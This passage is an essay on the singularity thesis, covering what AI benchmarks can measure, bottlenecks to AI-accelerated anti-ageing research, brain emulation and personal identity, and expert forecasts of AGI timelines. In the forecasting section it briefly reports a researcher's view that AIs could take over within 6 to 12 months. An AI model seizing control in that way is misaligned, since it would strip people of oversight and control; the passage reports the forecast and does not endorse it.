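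Consistency is easier to test than correctness. In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found that most of the language models they tested were biased towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas. Answering "no" to both "Should I report my colleague?" and "Should I keep quiet about him?" is contradictory advice, but a reader who saw only one of the answers might rate it highly. The models in all these studies are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer ones may be more consistent, but better ratings alone would not show that.

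### Whether human tests suit machines

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks many scores mislead because researchers lack good methods for measuring machine intelligence. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she calls AI an "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms. A person who passes a law exam can probably also spot what is odd about a client's story, because the two abilities tend to go together in people, but a machine might pass the exam by a method that doesn't give it that ability.

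Mitchell wants researchers to borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, because these subjects can't explain how they reached an answer. Her cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer. The horse had been watching for tiny movements that people unknowingly made when he reached the right number of taps.

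Researchers can look for similar tricks in AI by changing a test in ways that should not matter. In 2024 Martha Lewis and Mitchell used puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?" and then repeated them with a scrambled alphabet, which they showed to the test-taker. People did nearly as well, but the GPT models did much worse. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu replied that the scrambled version also tests a second ability, counting along a list, which those models did badly. They added that GPT-4 could solve the puzzles when allowed to run code.

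A common reply to Mitchell's concern is that testing on varied new tasks reduces the problem. A trick that wins one ARC-AGI-3 game is unlikely to win 54 others with different rules. The foundation also rejected levels that a player pressing keys at random would win more than once in 10,000 attempts. This is a good reply for such games. If a machine can learn dozens of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people need, one can reasonably expect it to learn the next game, even if its mechanism is alien. Predicting how it would handle a grieving client requires evidence from tasks more like that one.

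### Questions that nobody can mark

Even a perfect set of varied tests would leave out questions whose answers nobody knows how to mark. Humanity's Last Exam accepted only questions with a short, definite answer. The ARC Prize Foundation revised or dropped games that too few people could finish. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that a program could score reliably, usually in under ten minutes.

Researchers at Anthropic built a test of judgement about proposals for AI safety research. Experts often disagree about which of two proposals is better, so the researchers looked for pairs on which the experts agreed, and ended up with 92. They estimate that a human researcher would agree with the official choice 77% of the time. The test is useful, but it leaves out the proposals that divided the experts, and a scientist deciding what to work on may need judgement most in those cases.

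Suppose that 100 questions matter to people and researchers can mark answers to 40 of them. A machine that gets all 40 right might be able to answer all 100, or only those 40. Pollsters can estimate a whole country's views from a thousand people because they pick the people at random. The 40 questions are not a random sample of the 100, since they all have answers that researchers can mark, which makes them easy to train on and test.

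There is a little evidence about how much that feature helps. For four of their problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from the models and told them only that a score existed. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts', though four problems are too few to rule out chance. The experts had been able to see the scores, and they might also have been slower without them. The problems also still had a correct scoring method, which the models could try to guess.

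A defender of the computability premise can reply that more and more questions are becoming gradable. Before people built proof checkers, no machine could have marked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Models have also improved quickly on one new test after another, so it is reasonable to expect them to do well on the next. This argument is fairly strong for questions that have a definite answer but lack a convenient test. It does not extend to questions of value, where people disagree about what makes an answer good.

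## Evidence from biology on ending human limits

The question of whether a treatment lengthens human life has a definite answer, but there is no quick way to test it. Much of the singularity thesis's appeal comes from its promise to end ageing, so it matters a great deal how far better thinking could speed up the testing.

### Thinking and waiting

In late 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, gave the name "thinkism" to the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium, he accepted that machines more intelligent than people might well exist before 2045. But he argued that no intelligence could learn how cells age just by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it, because the literature doesn't contain the necessary data. Somebody has to do the experiments, and a cell's metabolism runs at its own pace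 however fast the experimenter thinks. A simulated cell could run faster, but researchers would still have to check it against real cells in "calendar time".

Faster thinking would speed up drug development only slightly if most of the time goes to trials and waiting. Suppose a drug programme takes ten years, two spent thinking and eight spent on trials and waiting. Infinitely fast thinking would cut the total to eight years, making the programme only 1.25 times as fast. Thinking just ten times as fast would already cut it to 8.2 years, so a superintelligence could save at most another 0.2 years.

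Kelly's claim about the literature is too strong, though, because published papers can contain answers that nobody has noticed. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson read papers on blood changes in Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers go numb in the cold, and papers on fish oil, which had the opposite effects on blood. No paper connected the two. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, but the idea still had to be tested, and a small trial in 1989 supported it.

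Protein folding is a similar case. Kelly illustrated thinkism with a scenario in which a new AI solves the folding problem for artificial proteins in a few hours. AlphaFold later succeeded with natural proteins without new experiments, but it depended on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over half a century. Thinking can achieve a great deal where such data exist, but nobody has a comparable collection of data on treatments that slow human ageing.

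### Fewer failures and better experiments

The calculation for the drug programme assumes that better thinking saves only thinking time. It could also reduce the number of trials, which can matter more. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. A laboratory that tests one drug at a time, spends ten years on each and finds that one in ten works would need 100 years on average to get a drug that works. If thinking took no time, each drug would take eight years and the average would fall to 80. If better judgement also raised the success rate to one in two, the average would fall to 16 years. Real companies would gain less because they test many drugs at once and abandon most failures early.

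*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, lists four ways to speed up research: do each experiment faster, do it more efficiently, run many in parallel, and choose the most useful ones. It also gives examples of ideas that people could have had centuries earlier. The materials for hot-air balloons existed in antiquity, but apparently nobody flew one until 1783. The examples are fair, but anyone can test a balloon in an afternoon. A treatment for ageing takes far longer to test, and running experiments in parallel doesn't shorten any of them, because laboratory mice take about two and a half years to grow old no matter how many are used.

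Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, tried to estimate how much intelligence can speed up. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), borrows an idea from economics. An air force with too few planes gains nothing from more pilots, and he asks what similarly runs short when intelligence is plentiful. He lists five limits:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
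- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- **Constraints from people.** Trials have to obey the law and avoid harming patients.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light.

Amodei guesses that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He rejects both an instant singularity and the view that extra intelligence would add little. He argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive most progress in biology, and that more talented researchers could make them ten times as often. For example, biologists knew about the bacterial system behind CRISPR in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

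CRISPR is good evidence that some discoveries could have come earlier. It is weaker evidence for a tenfold speed-up, because Amodei picked it from the ideas that worked. A brilliant biologist in the 1990s would have had to pick it out from many other bacterial curiosities that led nowhere.

He also argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, so detecting a benefit takes a huge study. Vaccines against COVID-19 worked very well and won approval in nine months. Their trials were also quick because infections were common. Pfizer's trial needed only about 170 cases among some 43,000 volunteers, and it reached that number in less than four months. A four-month trial of a drug against ageing could not show that 50-year-olds would live to 120, even if the drug worked perfectly.

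Amodei answers that researchers need biomarkers, measurements that show quickly whether ageing has slowed. Several "clocks" already estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on their DNA. But a drug could improve the measurement without improving the patient's health. In 2006 Pfizer stopped a trial of torcetrapib, which raised "good" cholesterol by more than half, because more patients had died taking it than in the comparison group. To find out whether a biomarker of ageing is reliable, researchers have to change it with a drug and then see how long people live. The first such test would be slow, but later trials could then go much faster.

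A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion, thinks Amodei is too cautious and doubts anyone can be confident that most of his bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. This is a reasonable objection to treating them as permanent, and Amodei expects machines to find ways around many of them over time, but it isn't a reason to expect a cure by any particular date.

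### Longevity escape velocity

People would not need a complete cure for ageing to live indefinitely if treatments improved quickly enough. Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medical progress adds at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year, making up for the year they have just lived. De Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, compared this to jumping off a cliff with a jet pack, which only delays the landing unless it is strong enough to carry the jumper away from the ground.

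At the ages when most people die, the risk of dying within the year rises by about 10% with each year of age. If medicine cut the risk at every age by about 10% a year, the two changes would roughly cancel out, and somebody whose risk is now 2% a year would stay at about 2% as they aged.

| Yearly fall in the risk at each age | Risk after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
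| None | 5.2% | 13.5% | 34.9% |
| 2% | 4.2% | 9.0% | 19.0% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.6% | 1.5% |

A person with a constant 2% risk of dying each year will live another 50 years on average, at any age. They could still die in an accident, so reaching longevity escape velocity would not make them immortal.

De Grey thought this was closer than it seemed. If the first treatments gave people 30% more healthy life, they would gain about 20 years, during which scientists could develop better treatments, and so on. He calculated that, if a 10% yearly fall continued indefinitely, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only 5 to 10 years younger than the first to reach 150. The argument depends on each new treatment arriving on time. People who reached 130 might have kinds of damage that doctors had never seen, and nobody could run a trial on 130-year-olds before there were any. De Grey expected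 researchers to anticipate such damage, but Kelly doubts that kind of foresight.

One of de Grey's forecasts was easier to check. He thought that with funding of perhaps $100 million a year, scientists would probably take no more than ten years to triple the remaining lifespan of mice already two-thirds of the way through their lives. Nobody had done this by 2014, but his field had received far less money than that.

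### What the lifespan record shows

No rich country has sustained a rise in life expectancy close to escape velocity, which is one year per year. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, cite an older finding that women's life expectancy in the leading country rose by three months a year for 160 years, a quarter of that speed. *Global Healthspan-Lifespan Gaps Among 183 World Health Organization Member States* puts Rwanda's gain above escape velocity, at about 1.1 years a year over two decades. But this is life expectancy at birth, which rises quickly when fewer children and young adults die, so it doesn't mean that a Rwandan of 70 gained a year of remaining life each year.

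Life expectancy gains in rich countries have slowed. Jay Olshansky, an epidemiologist at the University of Illinois Chicago, argued in 1990 that life expectancy was approaching a limit of about 85. In 2024 he and his colleagues examined the countries where people live longest and found an average gain of only six and a half years since 1990. The university's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing* quotes his view that many older people are living on "time that was manufactured by medicine", and that each new advance adds less of it. Saving a newborn adds about 80 years of life, but few newborns now die in rich countries, and saving an 80-year-old from a heart attack may add only a few years before cancer or dementia kills her.

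Forecasts by year of birth support this explanation. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) covers 23 rich countries. Life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each successive birth year from 1900 to 1938. For people born from 1939 to 2000, six forecasting methods predict a gain of only 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year. More than half the slowdown occurs because deaths before the age of five had little further to fall. The near doubling of life expectancy in the 20th century is therefore a poor precedent for Amodei's suggestion that AI could double it again, to 150. He acknowledges that the methods would have to be different, since the earlier gains came mostly from preventing early deaths.

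Bonnet and colleagues found signs that life expectancy can still rise. Across 450 regions of western Europe, its average yearly gain fell to 55 days for men and 35 for women by 2018–19, about half the 1990s rate. In the regions with the highest life expectancy, however, gains held fairly steady at about two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women. If people were near a fixed biological limit, gains should have slowed first in those regions.

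Olshansky's critics object to the title of his paper, which calls radical life extension in this century implausible. Ottsjo, in *Here we go again*, argues that the paper has no evidence for this claim. The disagreement is partly about the word "radical", which the paper applies to a gain in life expectancy of just 0.3 years a year, as Peter Attia's *Lifespan extension* explains. If that pace continued, 6% of Japanese women would live to 150, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*. The oldest person on record, Jeanne Calment, died at 122 in 1997.

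Ottsjo is right that a record of past medicine can't rule out a new kind of treatment. Almost all the gains so far came from preventing or treating particular diseases, and none came from a drug that slows ageing itself. Olshansky accepts this too, calling the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" and hoping that research on ageing will break it. So there is no evidence in the record that escape velocity is approaching, but we can infer little from it about what would happen if somebody found a way to slow ageing.

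Kurzweil expects longevity escape velocity soon. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter with the same title as Amodei's essay, quotes him as saying in 2024 that by 2029 diligent people would get back a full year for each year that passed. By June 2026 his predicted date was 2032, according to Business Today's *Could today's 40-year-olds live forever* (2026). The chapter also cites his 2009 claim that by 2024, when he was 76, technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty.

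His date is hard to reconcile with the length of trials. A treatment that needs eight years of testing would need to have entered trials in 2024 to reach patients in 2032. Better methods might shorten testing, but the treatment would also have to cut death rates by about 10% a year, and later treatments would have to keep doing so.

### AI-designed drugs and proteins

Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, best shows both the promise of AI drug design and the delay caused by testing. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target in the body and to design the molecule, and had a candidate drug after about 18 months, in early 2021. Results from 71 patients followed in June 2025. Over 12 weeks, the 18 patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while the 17 on a placebo lost an average of 20. This is encouraging, but the groups were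 far too small to settle whether the drug works, and testing had already taken much longer than design.

There is also a little evidence on whether AI reduces failures. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues tallied trial results through 2023 for drugs discovered with AI. In phase I, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase II, which tests whether a drug helps patients, four of ten succeeded, which is about average. Ten drugs are too few for a firm conclusion, and these were products of older AI. But the results suggest that designing a safe molecule is easier than predicting its effect on a disease.

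Newer models can design parts of drugs without specialised biological training. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described how general-purpose models use reasoning and code to work out the shapes of new proteins. In the main laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to attach to five targets in the body. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) reports that 35 of 322 designs, or 10.9%, bound their target. The paper that introduced RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported 19% for a partly different set of targets.

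oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) gives the results by target. Eighteen of the successes were for a single target, a protein involved in inflammation, and only one was for the hardest. The models did better at altering proteins that already worked. When they redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, 70% of the 182 new versions still bound.

A success rate of 11% is useful because a laboratory can test hundreds of proteins at once and throw away the failures. This is the kind of parallel experiment that Kelly's critics have in mind. But binding is only the first requirement of a drug. Researchers still have to find out whether a protein binds to anything else, whether it is stable and safe, and what it does in the body. They can't test hundreds of unproven drugs in people at once.

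AI can also help by running the cycle of experiment and revision. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes a test in which GPT-5 worked on a standard procedure for copying DNA. It proposed changes, received the laboratory results and revised its proposals. After several rounds the procedure was 79 times as efficient. The model needed the results of each round to plan the next, which is closer to Amodei's picture of AI as a biologist who directs experiments than to Kelly's picture of a mind that only reads.

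### Making old cells young

The most ambitious laboratory work on ageing tries to reverse it. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi found that four proteins can turn an adult mouse cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell. The body needs specialised cells to function, so researchers now try partial reprogramming. They expose cells to some of these proteins for a limited time, hoping to make the cells younger while preserving their specialised type, such as skin or liver.

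It has worked to a limited extent in mice. In 2024 the San Diego company Rejuvenate Bio reported using gene therapy to give very old mice three of the proteins. Treated mice lived another 18.5 weeks on average, compared with 8.9 weeks for untreated mice. The treatment more than doubled their remaining life but increased their total lifespan by only about 7%, because they were already 124 weeks old.

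Large effects in small animals may not carry over to people. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* (2025), an essay in favour of life extension, notes that silencing a single gene can nearly double the lifespan of a worm that normally lives about three weeks. De Grey argues that eating less, or taking drugs that imitate its effects, adds roughly the same absolute amount of time in long-lived species as in short-lived ones. If so, a method that adds a year to a mouse's life might add little more than a year to a person's. He therefore favours repairing the damage of ageing over slowing it.

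OpenAI and Retro Biosciences have used AI to improve proteins that reprogram cells. In cells in a dish, the redesigned proteins produced more than 50 times as much of certain stem-cell markers as the natural ones, according to oskarpearson in *OpenAI and Retro Biosciences Develop AI Model That Achieves 50x Improvement*. These markers show that a cell is changing, but they don't show that an animal will live longer.

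In January 2026 American regulators allowed Life Biosciences, a company in Boston, to begin the first human trial of partial reprogramming, in people with damaged optic nerves. The eye is a sensible place to start because it is small and doctors can watch it closely. Elsewhere in the body, the main danger is cancer, since cells reprogrammed too far can form tumours. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, co-written by a cancer biologist, gives this danger as one reason for doubting that reprogramming will ever let people live as long as they would like. The trial may show whether the method is safe in the eye, but testing whether it extends life will have to wait for much later trials.

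### Mapping and copying brains

If bodies prove too hard to repair, people might try to do without them through whole brain emulation, which requires a detailed copy of a particular brain. Present methods would destroy the brain, because researchers would have to preserve it, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software would then trace every neuron from slice to slice and record where it connects to others.

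| Brain or sample | Year | Cells | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous system of a roundworm | 1986 | 302 neurons | about 7,000 |
| Brain of an adult fruit fly | 2024 | 139,255 neurons | about 50 million |
| 1 mm³ of human cortex | 2024 | 57,000 | about 150 million |
| 1 mm³ of mouse cortex | 2025 | over 200,000 | about 500 million |
| Whole human brain | Not yet mapped | 86 billion neurons | about 100 trillion |

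A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's. The images of one cubic millimetre of human cortex took up 1,400 terabytes, and a whole brain is more than a million times larger. The cost of such imaging may fall sharply. In 2025 researchers in Austria and at Google showed that they could expand brain tissue about 16-fold and trace its wiring with an ordinary light microscope, which is much cheaper than an electron microscope.

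Even a small nervous system is hard to simulate. Scientists have had the worm's wiring diagram for 40 years, but nobody has used it to build a simulation that does everything the worm does. The diagram leaves out how strong each connection is and how it changes with experience. It also leaves out chemicals that carry signals between neurons with no direct connection. In 2023 a team at Princeton stimulated the worm's neurons one by one, recorded how the others responded, and found that the responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring.

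Simulations of the fly have been more encouraging. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated its brain using the wiring map and a very simple model of a neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. When they activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the neurons that extend the fly's feeding tube became active, as they do in a real fly. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated fly body that could walk and groom itself, although separate software turned a few of the brain's signals into the detailed movements. The model treats nearly all the neurons as identical and cannot learn, and it simulates what flies have in common rather than one fly's memories.

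Computing power is a smaller obstacle. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take about 10¹⁸ operations per second if a simple model of neurons is enough, and 10²² if the electrical details inside each neuron matter. The first would require about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the second about ten million. In November 2025 the Allen Institute in Seattle and its Japanese partners used a supercomputer to run a simulation the size of a whole mouse cortex, with nine million neurons. They filled in the wiring from general data because nobody has mapped the wiring of an individual mouse's cortex.

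Faster thinking alone would not be enough for brain emulation, because the necessary measurements of brains are still missing. Amodei considers uploading almost certainly possible in principle, but even with powerful AI he expects it to take longer than the 5 to 10 years his essay covers.

### Connecting brains to computers

Kurzweil hopes that people will merge with computers gradually and keep their brains. Current brain–computer interfaces are medical devices. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, and by January 2026 the company had given it to 21 people, most of them paralysed, who use it to control a cursor or other equipment by thought. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported that a man who had almost lost his speech to motor neurone disease could talk through a computer using 256 implanted electrodes. The system identified up to 97% of his words correctly,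 at about 32 words a minute, compared with around 150 in ordinary conversation.

These devices restore abilities that people have lost. Kurzweil's merger would have to add new ones, and current devices are very far from doing that. An implant with 1,024 electrodes has one for every 84 million neurons in the brain. Adding electrodes might not help as much as expected, because the brain itself may be slow. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology calculated in 2024 that people typing, speaking or playing video games express only about ten bits of information a second. If thought itself runs at that speed, a faster connection to a computer would carry far more information than the person could use. Kurzweil could answer that the computer would do most of the thinking, so the brain would not have to keep up. But then it is less clear that the person, rather than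 the computer, would be thinking faster.

### Whether the copy would be you

Even if engineers could emulate a human brain perfectly and the emulation were conscious, which philosophers dispute, it might be a different person from the original. Chalmers gives arguments for and against this in his 2010 paper on the singularity. The pessimistic argument starts with a scanner that leaves the original brain unharmed.

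1. A machine scans Dave's brain without damaging it, and a copy wakes up in a computer. Dave is still sitting in his chair, so the copy is not Dave.
2. In destructive uploading, a machine makes exactly the same copy but destroys Dave's brain in the process.
3. Destroying Dave's brain can't turn somebody else into Dave.
4. So destructive uploading kills Dave and leaves a copy of him behind.

The optimistic argument starts from gradual uploading, which resembles the neuron-by-neuron replacement in Chalmers's argument about experience.

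1. Each month, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with electronic parts that do the same job. He notices no difference.
2. Replacing 1% of a brain doesn't end a person's existence. So after each operation he is the same person as he was before it.
3. After 100 months his brain is entirely electronic, and no operation along the way turned him into someone else.
4. So Dave has survived, and he now runs on a computer.

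These conclusions are hard to reconcile, because the finished computer could be identical in both cases. If the surgeons replaced 1% every second, the gradual operation would take under two minutes and look much like the destructive one. Either the speed makes the difference between life and death, which seems odd, or one of the arguments is wrong. The optimistic argument is open to the same doubt as the proof that nobody is bald, since many harmless steps can add up to a large change. Chalmers thinks gradual uploading is the safest kind and is less sure about the destructive kind.

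Philosophers who accept the pessimistic conclusion often hold that a person is a living animal. An animal can't move into a computer, so on this view even gradual uploading eventually fails. Others hold that a person continues wherever their memories and character do, so any accurate copy could be the original. But engineers could run two copies with Dave's memories. These would be two people, so they couldn't both be Dave.

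Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that identity matters less than people suppose. On his view, a dying woman's concern should be whether somebody will carry on her memories, plans and affections, and a copy would do that about as well as she would. Some people find this comforting, but the same reasoning can also lead to the conclusion that ordinary survival from one day to the next is worth less than it seems.

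Neither faster thinking nor an experiment is likely to settle whether a copy of Dave would be Dave, since an accurate copy would claim to be him either way. Gradually replacing neurons would be the safer choice, but it is much harder to develop than a scanner for preserved brains. To finish within a year, surgeons would have to replace about 2,700 neurons every second in a living patient.

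## What experts and forecasters believe

AI researchers and professional forecasters disagree by decades about when machines will outdo people at everything. Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the questions. Some forecasters have also changed their predicted dates by years within a few months.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). One question was when machines without human help would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming science continued without serious disruption. The combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. A smaller survey the year before had put the 50% date at 2060.

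AI Impacts asked other participants when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their 50% date was 2116. But an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet it is 69 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats the gap as an effect of framing. Perhaps "occupation" made people picture the whole job of a surgeon or teacher, while "task" suggested something smaller. Either way, the estimates are not firm, because they shift by 69 years with the wording of the question.

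The dates also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Each participant gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fitted a curve to each person's answers and then merged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. A single date can mislead. In an extreme case, if half the researchers were certain that such machines would exist by 2030 and half were certain that they wouldn't exist before 2100, the average curve would reach 50% in 2030 and stay there for 70 years. A few people changing their minds could then move the 50% date by decades.

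The survey also included a version of Good's argument, which held that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in less than five years. Slightly more than half of the AI researchers who answered in 2023 thought there was at least about an even chance that this was broadly correct.

AI enthusiasts might have been more likely than sceptics to answer the survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* checked for this and found that most groups responded at similar rates. The check can't correct for selection into the field, because people who expect little from AI are less likely to make a career of it.

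Surveys from before 2025 are now mainly a record of what researchers believed at the time. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that in the early 2010s the median expert gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem, and their median answer was about 2054. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026, about 28 years earlier.

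*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a more recent survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is a preference about what should happen rather than a forecast, and someone could hold it because they think superintelligence is near or because they think much weaker systems are already dangerous.

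### A panel that expects a long wait

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, surveys a standing panel called LEAP. The panel's experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute asks the same questions of members of the public and of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events.

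In April and May 2026 the panel's median prediction for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050. The panel's definition, given in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), was AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work and costs no more than five times as much as a person. Lee contrasts this with the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report*, which in October predicted "AGI 2027" without defining it. That prediction cannot be scored fairly, because a believer and a sceptic could look at the same machine at the end of 2027 and disagree about whether it was AGI.

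Even a carefully defined question can be misreported. LEAP's first report described three scenarios for 2030 and seemed to give the one with rapid progress a 23% probability. The panellists had been asked what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that this scenario was the closest match to reality. That share can be very different from the probability, because an expert who was sure that progress would be moderate could still expect 23% of the other panellists to call it rapid. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post announcing the panel, welcomed the institute's correction.

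### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The earliest prominent dates come from the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its detailed 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. All of them also think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

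Their main evidence is a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. In August, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4% under even their most aggressive model.

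They then extended several recent trends to see when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

- If models' skill at choosing experiments keeps rising at its recent rate, it arrives by the end of 2027, even if AI speeds up research no further.
- If the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do keeps growing as it has, it arrives in late 2027.
- If the productivity gains that staff report keep growing exponentially, it arrives in mid-2028.

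The second trend is very steep. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported that in August AI completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The paper argues that automating this work could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the thousands who do it now. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that the GovAI paper's authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' scientists can see data that outsiders can't, but they also have careers and often money invested in rapid progress.

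The three trends are less independent than they look because they rely heavily on recent data from very few companies. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that staff may overstate how much AI helps them. They published quickly, warned of possible modelling errors, and could not determine why their previous model had been so wrong. METR is also uncertain about its own estimate and would not be surprised if progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its old rate. At the low end, AI's contribution would be modest. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the report convincing but regrets that Anthropic redacted parts of it. When Epoch AI asked two strong models to invent a new training method, neither came close to a recent human one.

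The table shows how much the forecasts differ in both the date and the thing being forecast.

| Source | Date of forecast | What AI must do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2116 |
| LEAP, reported by Lee | April–May 2026 | Outperform the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2050 |
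| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Beat top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

Apart from the limit on cost, LEAP's milestone is easier to reach than the AI Futures Project's, yet LEAP's median date is more than 20 years later. The disagreement is therefore larger than the gap between their dates. Some of it may arise because LEAP's panel answered six months before METR's report.

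Other forecasters have moved towards the AI Futures Project's views. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. He also devotes a section to the many sceptics. The agreement among the forecasters who moved is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them were reacting to the same METR report. If METR has overestimated the acceleration, they are all likely to be wrong.

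### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters' past results are the best guide to how much weight to give them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that developments they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

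Todd expected faster AI progress than most, but some of his forecasts were still far too low. As a member of LEAP, he predicted in 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI reached 94% by September. He had also given AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open mathematical problem by the end of 2027.

He blames two mistakes. One was to doubt that the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. The other was to add percentage points when he should have multiplied. If a model's score doubles from 2% to 4%, the same rate of progress would next take it to about 8%, not 6%, so a forecaster who adds points falls further behind each time. (The doubling has to slow down as scores approach 100%.)

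One of LEAP's forecasts was out of date almost as soon as the panel made it. The forecast was for METR's "time horizon", the length of the software tasks that a model can complete, measured by the time they take a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the panel's median predictions for the longest tasks that any model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026: 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. But Todd notes that a model had already reached three hours in April. METR published its measurement on 8 May, when the survey was nearly over.

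A much smaller scorecard, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), gives a different impression. It had settled five predictions by September, and four had failed. The failures included Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The two results are compatible because the Ledger deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, and people who want attention have reason to make bold ones. Five cases are also too few to say much about forecasters in general.

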